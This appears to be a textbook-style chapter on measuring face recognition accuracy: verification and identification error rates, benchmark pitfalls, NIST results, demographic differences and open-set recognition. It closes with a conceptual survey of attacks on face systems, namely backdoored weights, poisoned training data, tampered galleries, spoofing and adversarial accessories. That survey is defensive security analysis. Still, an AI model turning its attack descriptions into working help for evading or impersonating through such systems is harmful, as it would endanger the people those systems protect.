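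Keeping people separate across folds doesn't prevent a downloaded network from having been trained on people in the test set. Zehavi and colleagues note that VGGFace2 and LFW both consist largely of celebrity photos from the internet, so a network trained on one may already have learned from people in the other. Huang and colleagues agreed that a secret test set is the best protection against methods that fit the test, but they made the LFW test pairs public for practical reasons. They warned that even picking the best of several methods by their final score makes that score too high, which is hard to avoid when a whole field publishes results on the same 6,000 pairs.

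### Equal accuracy, different systems

LFW has as many mated as non-mated pairs, so accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (FMR + FNMR) / 2

and any two systems with the same sum of errors get the same score. The table shows two that both reach FaceNet's 99.35%. The last two columns apply their error rates to the company's door.

| System | FMR | FNMR | Errors on LFW (non-mated + mated) | Employees turned away per 10,000 | Chance that a stranger with a stolen card gets in |
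|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3 + 36 | 120 | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | 1.2% | 0.1% | 36 + 3 | 10 | 1 in 83 |

A would suit a bank vault, and B might well suit a gym better. They could even be the same network at two thresholds. We can't tell from the published 99.35% whether FaceNet is closer to A, closer to B, or somewhere in between.

Choosing the threshold by accuracy has a related problem. Accuracy on balanced pairs gives false matches and false non-matches equal weight, which is right under the cost formula above only for one particular combination of error costs and impostor rate. Measuring accuracy on real traffic wouldn't help either, because if one person in 10,000 at the door is an impostor, a door that opens for everybody is 99.99% accurate.

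In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother, the computer scientist who administers NIST's face recognition tests, says that a single percentage can't express the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm, so the standard way to report it is to plot the FMR against the FNMR. How much each error matters depends on the application.

### Look-alikes

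The measured errors depend as much on the choice of non-mated pairs as on the threshold. Many of LFW's non-mated pairs are easy to tell apart, because two people picked without regard to appearance will often differ in sex, age or skin colour. SLLFW keeps LFW's people and mated pairs but replaces its 3,000 non-mated pairs with pairs of people who look alike.

Zehavi and colleagues report that the accuracy of the same FaceNet model falls from 99.35% to 94.85% on SLLFW. Errors rise from 39 to 309, and the sum of FMR and FNMR rises from 1.3% to 10.3%. With a second set of weights, trained on a different collection, accuracy falls from 98.30% to 92.75%. The pairs are hard for people too, who get about 92% of them right.

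The 270 extra errors include false non-matches as well as false matches. Non-mated pairs are closer together in SLLFW than in LFW, so the most accurate threshold is stricter and rejects some mated pairs that matched under the LFW threshold. Keeping the LFW threshold for SLLFW would have produced fewer false non-matches and more false matches.

Neither test measures the FMR at an actual door. LFW is closer to the case where a stranger finds a card in the street, and SLLFW to the case where someone borrows a card from a person who looks similar. Zehavi and colleagues call SLLFW the more realistic benchmark because people would expect a deployed system to tell similar faces apart. That seems right for a passport gate, since anyone who plans to travel on another person's passport has reason to pick a look-alike. But SLLFW works better as a stress test than as a forecast of the FMR, because another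 network's embeddings determined which pairs went into it, and no one knows how often impostors find a match that good.

### How many pairs a low error rate needs

If LFW's 3,000 non-mated pairs are independent, a system that makes no false matches on them has an FMR below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a true FMR of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't support a much lower bound. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n independent trials put the true rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

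To support a claimed FMR of 1 in 10,000 in this way, a tester needs 30,000 independent non-mated pairs without an error, and 3 million pairs for a claim of 1 in a million. LFW is too small to distinguish an FMR of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in a million, so no result on it can show that a system is fit for use at a border.

The estimated rate is still imprecise when a test produces only a few errors. System A's three false matches in 3,000 pairs are compatible with a true FMR from about 0.02% to 0.29%. A tester needs about 100 errors to estimate a rate to within roughly 20% either way. If the rate is 1 in a million, that takes about 100 million pairs.

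The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so photos of 14,200 people, one each, give more than 100 million non-mated pairs. But these pairs aren't independent. In the company's first group, each of the 1,000 employees appears in 999 non-mated pairs. If one man's embedding happens to lie close to many others, he alone may account for 20 of the 50 false matches, and a different sample of employees might not include anyone like him. The 499,500 pairs therefore hold much less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

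A sensible way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample people instead of pairs. The company draws 1,000 employees at random from the second group, allowing repeats, and recomputes the FMR on pairs of different people among them. It does this a few hundred times. The spread of the results shows how much the FMR depends on who happens to be in the test.

Mated pairs are harder to collect because each one requires two photos of the same person. The company has only 1,000 in each group. If ten pairs in a group fail to match, the FNMR is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That is probably precise enough to plan reception staffing, but it wouldn't be enough to choose between two vendors whose rates differ by 0.1 percentage points.

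### NIST's current figures

The main public source for very low error rates is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of official photos that the developers don't have. This avoids two of LFW's weaknesses, the public test set and the small number of pairs. The verification part, FRTE 1:1, fixes a strict FMR for each type of image and reports the resulting FNMR.

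The table gives the lowest FNMRs after the October and November 2026 updates, as listed in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

| Images compared | Fixed FMR | Lowest FNMR | Honest people rejected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police booking photos | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 20 |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 14 |
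| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 28 |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in a million | 3.72% | 372 |

Several developers share first place in each of the first three rows, and no algorithm leads in all four. The leaders differ very little. On booking photos, four developers have 0.20% and another twelve have 0.21%, a difference of one rejection in 10,000 comparisons.

How the photo is taken affects the error rate far more than the choice among leading algorithms. Self-service kiosks often catch travellers in poor light or looking away from the lens. The leading algorithms reject about 0.15% of mated pairs on the visa and border photos, but the same algorithms reject close to 4% on kiosk photos. An airport will reduce errors more by getting travellers to face the camera than by switching from the fifth-best algorithm to the best.

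Two of the rows are somewhat uncertain. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), an article on the September results, reports 0.16% for one algorithm on pairs of border photos and 0.53% for another on kiosk photos, both far better than other algorithms' results. The later article mentions neither result and doesn't explain the difference. Both articles put most leading algorithms at roughly 4% on kiosk photos.

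Error rates vary much more across the whole field than among the top algorithms. NIST's list had more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, and one ranked 112th on pairs of border photos had an FNMR of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That is nearly four times the best rate in the table. From 30 November 2026, developers entering NIST's separate test of gallery searches for the first time must have at least one algorithm with an FNMR of 2.5% or less on visa and border photos, at an FMR of 1 in a million. About three in ten of the algorithms with a result on those photos don't meet this requirement, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports, so having been tested by NIST is not much of a recommendation by itself.

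These figures are not comparable with FaceNet's 99.35%, which combines both kinds of error at a threshold chosen for accuracy, on news photos. NIST's figures are FNMRs at a very low FMR, on official photos. They also come from what ISO calls a technology evaluation, in which the tester runs algorithms on stored images. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system with test subjects, and an operational evaluation tests it in its real setting with its actual users. Only the last two can measure what happens when a traveller looks the wrong way, tries twice and gives up.

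### One threshold for different groups

An overall FMR is an average, and the rate for a particular group of people can be far from it. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures this by comparing high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that its overall FMR is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then computes each group's FMR at that threshold.

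They sum up the inequality in several ways, for instance as the ratio of the worst group's FMR to the best group's. Another measure is the Gini coefficient, the average difference between groups divided by the average rate, which is 0 if all the groups have the same FMR. In the September 2026 results, the median algorithm had a Gini coefficient of 0.62 and the most even one 0.25, Biometric Update reports. (The article gives the overall FMR as 0.0003, ten times the value on NIST's own page.)

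The pattern is consistent across developers. West Africa fared worst of the regions with 97.3% of the algorithms, and Eastern Europe fared best with 86.9%. Women fared worse than men with 98.8%, and people aged 65 and over fared worst of the age groups with 98.2%. An algorithm with a low overall error rate can still have uneven error rates across groups. Two developers' new algorithms moved into the top five for visa and border photos, but their coefficients, 0.68 and 0.73, were both worse than the median.

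NIST explains that such differences in FMR arise even with excellent photos, when an algorithm's similarity scores for one group are shifted relative to another's. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from that group. A small shift can change the FMR greatly because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores. Suppose the cosines of non-mated pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.40 then gives an FMR of about 0.00003. At the same threshold, a group with a mean of 0.05 has an FMR of about 0.00023, seven times as high, and a group with a mean of 0.10 has an FMR of about 0.0013, more than 40 times as high. Even the curves with means of 0 and 0.10 would overlap over about 62% of their area.

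Differences in the FNMR have more to do with photography. NIST mentions cameras that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and fixed-height cameras that photograph very tall or very short people at an angle. An operator can reduce these problems with better lighting and an adjustable camera, but neither will reduce a difference in FMR that comes from the network.

How much these differences matter is disputed. A large NIST study published in 2019 covered people from 24 countries and found false match rates for people from East Africa up to 100 times the baseline. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that such figures look large only in relative terms, since nearly all the comparisons between countries, outside Somalia, gave false match rates below 1%. Absolute rates do determine how many errors occur, but 1% is too high a rate for a system with a target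 of 1 in 10,000. If a group has an FMR of 1%, a card stolen from someone in that group works a hundred times as often as the operator intended, which makes that group's cards the ones worth stealing.

The same arithmetic explains why a threshold set on one population can fail on another. If the company's workforce were spread evenly over NIST's 50 groups, only about one non-mated pair in 50 would consist of two people from the same group. In the extreme case where only those pairs ever match by mistake, a measured FMR of 1 in 10,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 200 between people of the same sex, age group and origin. If the company then used the same network and threshold at a factory where nearly everyone is a young man from the same region, the FMR would rise towards 1 in 200.

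The mated scores can shift as well. If both photos of each employee come from the personnel office, they share the same lighting and photographer, and the FNMR measured on them will be lower than the rate for a camera above a door. The company should pair each employee's office photo with one from the door camera, just as NIST pairs visa photos with border photos. For the same reason, Biometric Update advises buyers to ask vendors for results on the NIST images closest to their own conditions, and to specify in the contract the exact version of the algorithm that produced those results.

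If a group's FMR is too high, the simplest remedy is to set everyone's threshold by that group instead of by the average. In the bell-curve example, the group with a mean of 0.10 needs a threshold of 0.50 to bring its FMR back to 0.00003. Every mated pair with a cosine between 0.40 and 0.50 then becomes a false non-match. With a separate threshold for each group, the other groups would not have to meet the stricter one, but the system would have to know or guess each person's group, and an impostor might gain by being put in the wrong one. A network with more even scores across groups is the better solution if the operator can get one, but it would produce new embeddings, so the company would have to repeat all five steps.

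## Comparing one image with many and rejecting strangers

Suppose the company with 2,000 employees stops issuing cards. People at the door no longer claim a specific identity, so the system has to rank all 2,000 templates by their cosine similarity to the new face. If the best one reaches the threshold, the door opens. Otherwise, the system reports no match.

The company had set its threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The system now compares a stranger's image with 2,000 employee images, so the stranger no longer needs a stolen card. If the company keeps the same threshold and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%.

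To get the stranger's chance back down to 1 in 10,000, the company needs an FMR of about 1 in 20 million. If non-mated cosines follow the earlier bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold has to rise from 0.37 to 0.53. The table shows four searches at the new threshold, with the gallery cut to three people.

| Person at the door | Cosine with Ana | Cosine with Ben | Cosine with Carla | Answer |
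|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.28 | Ana |
| Carla, badly lit | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | Nobody |
| A stranger | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.35 | Nobody |
| A stranger who looks like Ben | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.20 | Ben |

### Rank-1 accuracy and the identification error rates

NIST measures such searches with two error rates, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, define for a gallery of N people and a threshold T. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers strangers, and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) covers enrolled people:

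FPIR = strangers' searches that return anyone at or above T ÷ all strangers' searches

FNIR = enrolled people's searches that don't return the right person at or above T ÷ all enrolled people's searches

In the table, one of the two strangers gets a name and one of the two enrolled people doesn't, so both rates are 50%.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of enrolled people's searches in which the right person comes first, whatever the score. It is 100% in the table, because Carla's best match is Carla even though 0.44 is too low to open the door. Strangers don't enter the calculation at all. If the company removed the threshold and let everybody in, its rank-1 accuracy would still be 100%. (Koch's 20-way test measures rank-1 accuracy with a gallery of 20.)

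The same thing happens on real photos. In 2021, the best algorithms ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches of a gallery of 12 million police booking photos. When the threshold was set so that one stranger in 1,000 caused a false alarm, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people. Most of the people they missed still ranked first, but their scores were below the threshold.

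Grother and colleagues call it bad practice to test only with enrolled people. A developer who knows that every probe has a match in the gallery can build software that always guesses, without any penalty in the test.

Some operators want to see candidates even when no match is strong. A detective with one photo from a robbery may set the threshold to zero and look through the top 50 candidates. The FPIR is then 100% by design, because the search returns 50 people even if the robber isn't in the gallery, and a human has to reject them all. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links false arrests to cases where the top candidate was not the person in the photo. It also notes that when the person is enrolled, modern networks usually rank them first. The dangerous case is therefore a search for someone who isn't enrolled, which rank-1 accuracy doesn't measure.

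### How false alarms grow with the gallery

A stranger avoids a false match in one comparison with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the stranger avoids all N with probability (1 − FMR)^N, which gives

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the FPIR is 1.0% for 1,000 people enrolled, 9.5% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. With a million enrolled, almost every stranger is falsely matched. When the FPIR is small, it is close to the FMR multiplied by the number of people enrolled, so a gallery ten times as large needs an FMR one-tenth as high to keep the same FPIR. Grother and colleagues calculate that in NIST's gallery of 12 million, an FPIR of 0.25% corresponds to about one false match in 5 billion comparisons. The FMR of 1 in a million that NIST uses for border photos would produce about 12 false matches per search in that gallery.

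Real comparisons aren't independent, partly because all N of them use the same probe. Suppose 1% of strangers have faces that the network confuses with one enrolled person in 1,000, while the other 99% never match anyone by mistake. The average FMR is still 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 people enrolled, however, only the 1% produce false matches, so the FPIR is 1% rather than the 9.5% the formula predicts. Each of their searches returns about ten wrong names, so the average number of wrong names per search, which NIST calls selectivity, is 0.1 either way. Concentrating the false matches on a few strangers lowers the FPIR, but those strangers are misidentified in almost every search.

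The make-up of the gallery can push the rate in either direction. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, replace the single FMR with one for comparisons within a group and another for comparisons between groups:

FPIR for group x = 1 − (1 − FMR within x)^(members of x) × (1 − FMR between groups)^(everyone else)

Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 10,000 between two women or two men, and 1 in 100,000 between a woman and a man. In a gallery of 500 women and 500 men, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 5.4% for strangers of either sex. If 900 of the 1,000 are men, the FPIR is 8.7% for men and 1.9% for women, although the pairwise FMRs are the same for both sexes.

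Drozdowski and colleagues checked this with an open-source ArcFace network on a collection of booking photos. The network's FMR was almost four times as high among women as among men. But when the gallery was 90% men, men had a higher false alarm rate than women. The formula predicted the ratio between the sexes very well but somewhat overestimated the rates, as expected if false matches cluster on a few probes.

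Relatives are a harder problem. In Grother and colleagues' test of twins, photos of one twin very often matched the other, even at a threshold that only one stranger in 1,000 would pass. The larger a gallery is, the more likely it is to contain a stranger's twin or sibling, or a second record of someone under another name. Raising the threshold enough to reject these matches also rejects many enrolled people whose photos are old or poor.

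The formula also assumes that the software makes N separate comparisons. Some products use an index to skip most of the gallery, and others adjust the scores so that one threshold gives roughly the same FPIR at any gallery size. The company should therefore treat the formula as a planning estimate and measure the FPIR directly. It can enrol one of its two groups of 1,000 and search with photos of the other. Even if none of those searches produces a false alarm, the company can only conclude from the 3/n rule that the FPIR is below about 0.3%.

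### NIST's latest identification results

NIST tests gallery searches in a separate part of its evaluation, FRTE 1:N. It usually sets each algorithm's threshold to give an FPIR of 0.3% and reports the FNIR. The table shows the booking-photo results from the 4 September 2026 update, as reported in Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. The medians cover the algorithms with results at every gallery size, and the last column shows a leading algorithm from the Chinese company SenseTime.

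| People enrolled | Median FNIR | SenseTime's FNIR |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.61% | 0.06% |
| 3 million | 1.24% | 0.07% |
| 6 million | 2.58% | 0.14% |
| 12 million | 10.34% | 1.95% |

SenseTime's miss rate barely changes as the gallery grows to 3 million people, then jumps. Twins, siblings and duplicate records probably explain much of this. Once they account for more than 0.3% of strangers' searches, the threshold has to rise above their scores, into the range where many genuine matches lie. An algorithm's result on a gallery of a million is a poor guide to its performance on a national database.

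The best FNIR on the largest gallery has fallen since 2021, when the best algorithms had rates of 3% to 5%. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that the French company Idemia achieved 1.11% with 12 million people enrolled, at an FPIR of 0.1%.

Image quality still makes a large difference. Idemia's algorithm has an FNIR of 0.05% when it searches 1.6 million booking photos with another booking photo, 0.55% with a webcam picture, and 7.50% with a side view. The rate is 0.13% for border photos searched against visa photos, but 4.74% for kiosk photos. Grother and colleagues also found that a gap of up to 18 years between two photos raised the FNIR far more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million did.

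These figures may soon change. NIST published its last update before a pause in early October. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules* reports that the tests will reopen on 30 November 2026 with new datasets, which will include images from more kinds of cameras, more variation in quality and longer gaps between photos.

### Most watchlist alarms can be false

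Suppose 100,000 people walk past a large station's cameras each day, and ten of them are on a police watchlist. The system in this example has the 0.3% FPIR that NIST uses and an FNIR of 5%, which is close to Idemia's result on kiosk photos.

- The ten wanted people set off 10 × 95% = 9.5 alarms on average.
- The other 99,990 people set off 99,990 × 0.3% ≈ 300 alarms.

About 97% of the alarms are false, although an officer who hears that the system wrongly flags only 0.3% of innocent people might assume that an alarm is almost certainly right. Eliminating misses would hardly help, since it would add only half a true alarm per day. If only one of the 100,000 people were wanted, more than 99.6% of the alarms would be false.

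Someone also has to check the alarms. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office where staff can review ten cases an hour. At that rate, reviewing the station's 310 alarms would take 31 hours of work every day.

Reducing the FPIR to 0.01% would leave about ten false alarms a day, roughly as many as true ones if the FNIR stayed at 5%, though the stricter threshold would raise the FNIR somewhat. A short watchlist makes a low FPIR much easier to reach. With 500 people on the list, 0.01% requires an FMR of about 1 in 5 million, which is far less strict than the FMR needed to search 12 million people. An operator with a short list and a large crowd should therefore aim well below NIST's 0.3%. The remaining false alarms won't be spread evenly, since a commuter who resembles someone on the list may be stopped every morning.

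Cameras that film crowds usually produce worse images than kiosks do. In *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition on finding and identifying faces in crowded scenes, two entries recognised 86% to 88% of the people on the watchlist when allowed one false identification per image. At that rate, a camera that took one image per second would produce 3,600 false identifications an hour.

### When the probe is worse than the test photos

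A threshold chosen on good photos can fail badly on poor ones. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) chose a cosine threshold of 0.495 on sharp booking photos, with 12,926 people enrolled and two photos of each. At that threshold, the system was right for 99.8% of both enrolled people and strangers. When they shrank the probe photos to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged them again, the system recognised only 0.9% of enrolled people at the same threshold. It still rejected every stranger, so monitoring only false alarms would not have revealed the failure.

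Blurring lowers the cosine similarities of mated pairs until they overlap with those of non-mated pairs. The best threshold for the degraded probes, 0.322, gave the right decision only about 65% of the time. An operator would also need to know each probe's quality in advance to pick the right threshold.

Pangelinan and colleagues propose a rule without a threshold. They run the search with ten copies of the AdaFace network, each trained separately from different random starting weights, and accept a name only if all ten rank the same person first. An enrolled person's own template in the gallery tends to come first in every copy, but a stranger has no template there, so the copies tend to pick different look-alikes.

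On the most degraded probes, the rule recognised 33% of enrolled people and rejected 98.4% of strangers, which gave it about the same overall accuracy as the best possible threshold. When it accepted an enrolled person's degraded probe, however, it gave the right name at least 97% of the time across all the galleries, compared with 66% to 84% for the best threshold.

On sharp probes, though, the rule accepted about 6% of strangers, 20 times NIST's FPIR of 0.3%. In the station, that would mean about 6,000 false alarms a day. The rule seems better suited to a detective with one blurred photo than to a camera in a crowd. The experiment used artificial blur, photos of Black men only and ten networks with the same design and training data, so the result could be better or worse under other conditions.

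### Classifiers that reject unknown classes

Researchers outside face recognition usually start from a classifier with K fixed classes and teach it to answer "none of these". Scheirer and colleagues gave this problem its standard formulation in 2013. They used the name "open space" for the region far from any training data, where an ordinary classifier still gives confident labels, and defined the open-space risk of a classifier as

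open-space risk = volume of open space labelled as known ÷ total volume labelled as known

Suppose the training examples of cats fill a disc of radius 1. A classifier that labels everything within radius 3 as a cat covers nine times the area of the disc. Eight ninths of the area it covers is open space, so its open-space risk is 0.89. With a radius of 1.2, the risk is 0.31. Too small a radius would reject real cats, so training has to minimise a weighted sum of the open-space risk and the error on known examples.

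The threshold in a gallery search limits this risk, because each template matches only directions within a certain angle of it. Each newly enrolled person adds another patch of the sphere where a stranger would be accepted, so false alarms grow with N.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, adds rejection to a trained neural network. For each class, it averages the network's outputs over correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances between those images' outputs and the average. For a new image, OpenMax uses the curve to estimate the probability that the image is too far from the class average to belong, and moves a corresponding part of the class's score to an extra class, "unknown".

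For example, suppose a network scores three classes 5, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 94% for the first class, but the image is so far from the average of that class that the curve gives a 90% chance that it doesn't belong. A simplified version that adjusts only the top class moves 90% of the score of 5 to "unknown". The scores are then 4.5 for "unknown" and 0.5, 2 and 1 for the three classes, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 88%.

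OpenMax needs many images of each class to fit its curves, so it doesn't suit a one-shot gallery. A related method from Scheirer and colleagues works with a single reference because it fits its curve to the scores from one search. A best cosine of 0.45 is probably a real match if the next scores are 0.20 and 0.19, because it stands out from them, but probably not if they are 0.43 and 0.42.

### AUROC and the open-set classification rate

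A common measure for classifiers that can reject unknown images is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. *SmoothOperator* (2026) points out that AUROC does not measure whether known images get the right class.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve takes this into account. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, define its two axes as follows:

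correct classification rate = known images with the right class and a score of at least T ÷ all known images

false positive rate = unknown images with a score of at least T ÷ all unknown images

The area under the OSCR curve is the probability that a random known image gets both the right class and a higher score than a random unknown one. Suppose four known images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, two unknown images score 0.7 and 0.3, and the classifier gives the second known image the wrong class. The known image scores higher in six of the eight known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Two of those six pairs include the misclassified image, so only four of the eight count toward the area under the OSCR curve, which is 0.50.

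For a gallery search, the false positive rate is the FPIR, and the correct classification rate is 1 − FNIR if only the top candidate counts. The area under the curve is less useful to the station's operator because it averages over all false positive rates, and the operator cares only about very low ones.

After OpenMax, researchers developed many specialized methods for rejecting unknown classes. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze and colleagues asked whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could do as well. They found that accuracy on known classes correlated strongly with the ability to reject unknown ones, and that improving accuracy with standard training techniques also improved rejection. A plausible reason is that features which separate known classes well also leave fewer unknown images close to those classes.

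Later results fit this pattern. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a classifier of epileptic seizures from brain recordings correctly classified only 55% to 74% of known cases, and the better of two rejection scores reached an AUROC of 0.64. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared three pretrained image networks without further training. With the best of four rejection scores, the older ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.65, while CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, reached 0.88. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. But CLIP may have had an unfair advantage, because its huge training set could have included many of the classes treated as unknown. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch to avoid this problem.

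Van den Bergh and colleagues tested 25 combinations of training and rejection methods. Some training methods use extra images that belong to none of the known classes and teach the network to give these images short feature vectors. These methods worked well on small tests with four known classes. On larger tests with ImageNet photos, where the extra images resembled known classes, the network also shortened the vectors of those known classes and lost information that no later step could restore. Adding one output for "none of these" avoided the problem and did better at both scales. The researchers conclude that small tests with such extra images don't predict how a method will do at large scale.

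## What the operator has to trust and what an accuracy test leaves out

The error rates so far describe people who show the camera their own ordinary faces. Testers call a stranger who does this a zero-effort impostor. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, replaced the term "Active Impostor Attempt" with "Zero-Effort Impostor Attempt" in April 2017, according to the revision history of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). An active impostor would look for a way to make the system fail.

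When the company's door opens, the operator can conclude that the right employee is standing there only if the measured FMR is low and six other things are also true.

| Assumption | Who could break it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are those the trainer intended | The trainer, the site hosting the network, or anyone who uploads an altered copy | The weight file, before the operator installs it |
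| The training data were sound | Whoever collects or labels the images | Some of the training images or labels |
| The stored templates are true | A dishonest employee, or someone who tampers with enrolment | Presence at enrolment, or write access to the gallery |
| The camera input is a live face | Anyone in front of the camera | A mask, photo or screen, or a way to feed in a file |
| The people in the test represent the people in use | A vendor who picks a flattering test, or nobody at all | The choice of test photos |
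| Errors don't depend on an attacker's choice | An impostor who picks a look-alike, or anyone who has tampered with the network | A suitable victim, or any of the access above |

### Who handles the network before the operator

*Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) describes how a downloaded network typically reaches an operator. One institution collects face images from the web and labels them with existing software. Another trains a network on those images and publishes it. The operator then downloads the network, runs some accuracy tests and installs it. A dishonest data collector could mislabel images, a dishonest trainer could change the training itself, and a dishonest host could replace the finished file.

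The attacker may not need any of these jobs. Zehavi and colleagues consider a stranger who downloads a public network, edits its last layer and uploads the result as an improved version. The claim is believable because retraining only the last layer is normal practice.

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Unnervik reports that a security firm found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, with code that could run when a user loaded them. Hugging Face now offers a file format that can't contain such code, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the network's weights. As of 2024, Unnervik knew of no such backdoor found in real use. This is weak reassurance, because Unnervik and colleagues admit that without thorough detection methods we can only speculate about whether it has happened.

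Operators know even less about the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

All of this applies to each network in the system, including the face detector and the liveness check. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 configurations under 15 attack scenarios and found that a single backdoored network can compromise a whole system, even if that network doesn't compute the embeddings. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) reports that poisoned data can put a backdoor into the liveness check.

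### The gallery, the camera and the test

An attacker can also corrupt the gallery without changing the networks. Someone with write access to the company's database could replace a template. Without that access, an attacker could have a complicit employee enrol while wearing a particular pattern, or could tamper with the room where registration photos are taken. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) proposes installing modified LED lamps in advance, so that the photos carry the attacker's pattern.

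How plausible this is depends on who makes the references. Zehavi and colleagues point out that a passport photo is on a state-issued document that is hard to forge, and that a watchlist may come from a carefully curated government database. A company's enrolment desk is probably easier to fool.

Of these attacks, only faking the live face has a long record of real use. NIST reports that ID.me, which several US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a man wearing various wigs got fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

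An attacker who can feed an image file into the software doesn't have to stand in front of a camera. This is easier when users send pictures from their own phones than when the company owns both the camera and its cable. NIST's latest Digital Identity Guidelines include requirements for detecting these injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

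The last two assumptions in the table can fail even without tampering. The company's threshold would be wrong for the factory full of young men from one region, and an impostor who borrows a look-alike's card is deliberately seeking a false match. If an attacker has tampered with the network, the impostor doesn't need a look-alike, because the attacker can make the network confuse two people who look nothing like each other.

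### Attacks on the input and attacks on the embedding

The door opens if

cos(f(x), f(r)) ≥ t

where x is the image from the camera, r is the reference image, f is the network and t is the threshold. An attack at test time changes x. A mask or a replayed photo shows the camera another person's face. An adversarial accessory, such as the printed eyeglass frames that NIST describes, carries a pattern that the attacker has computed to push the embedding towards someone else's or away from the wearer's own.

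These attacks are hard to carry out under supervision. Zehavi and colleagues note that many of the accessories look odd, that border officers can ask travellers to take off their glasses, and that computing the pattern often requires the reference images stored in the system.

An attack on the embedding changes f instead. Some backdoors still need a trigger in the image, but the attacker can choose an inconspicuous one, such as a headband, a tattoo or an ordinary pair of glasses. Unnervik explains that to find an adversarial pattern, an attacker has to search an unaltered network for a weakness, whereas with a backdoor the attacker designs the trigger and then alters the network to respond to it.

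Other backdoors need no separate trigger, because a good face network already separates each person from everyone else. If the embeddings of all photos of one man lie in the same narrow cone, an attacker can change the embeddings in that cone and leave the others almost unchanged. The man's own face then activates the backdoor, possibly without his knowledge. He passes the liveness check because he is a live person in front of the camera, and a guard who looks at him sees nothing unusual.

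NIST defines backdoor poisoning more narrowly, by its use of a trigger pattern, and describes backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both the training and test data. The attack by Zehavi and colleagues requires control of neither. In NIST's terms, it is closer to model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the network's weights.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want any of four wrong results, two of which involve a stored reference and two of which only link sightings.

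| Goal | Wrong answer needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A person doesn't match their own reference | A wanted man walks past the station's cameras |
| Unlinkability | Two sightings of one person don't match | Two street cameras record the same woman as two people |
| Impersonation | A person matches someone else's reference | A traveller uses another person's passport |
| False linkage | Sightings of two different people match | A burglar seems to have been in another street at the time |

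Zehavi and colleagues call the first goal anonymity. "Evasion" can be confusing because machine learning researchers also use "evasion attack" for any attack that alters the input at test time, including wearing printed glasses to impersonate someone.

Evasion and unlinkability both require false non-matches between photos of one person, so the altered network has to scatter that person's embeddings. If it moved them all to the same new direction, any two embeddings it computed would still match each other. At the company's door, evasion would only lock an employee out, but it could let someone get a second identity card from an agency that searches for duplicates before issuing one.

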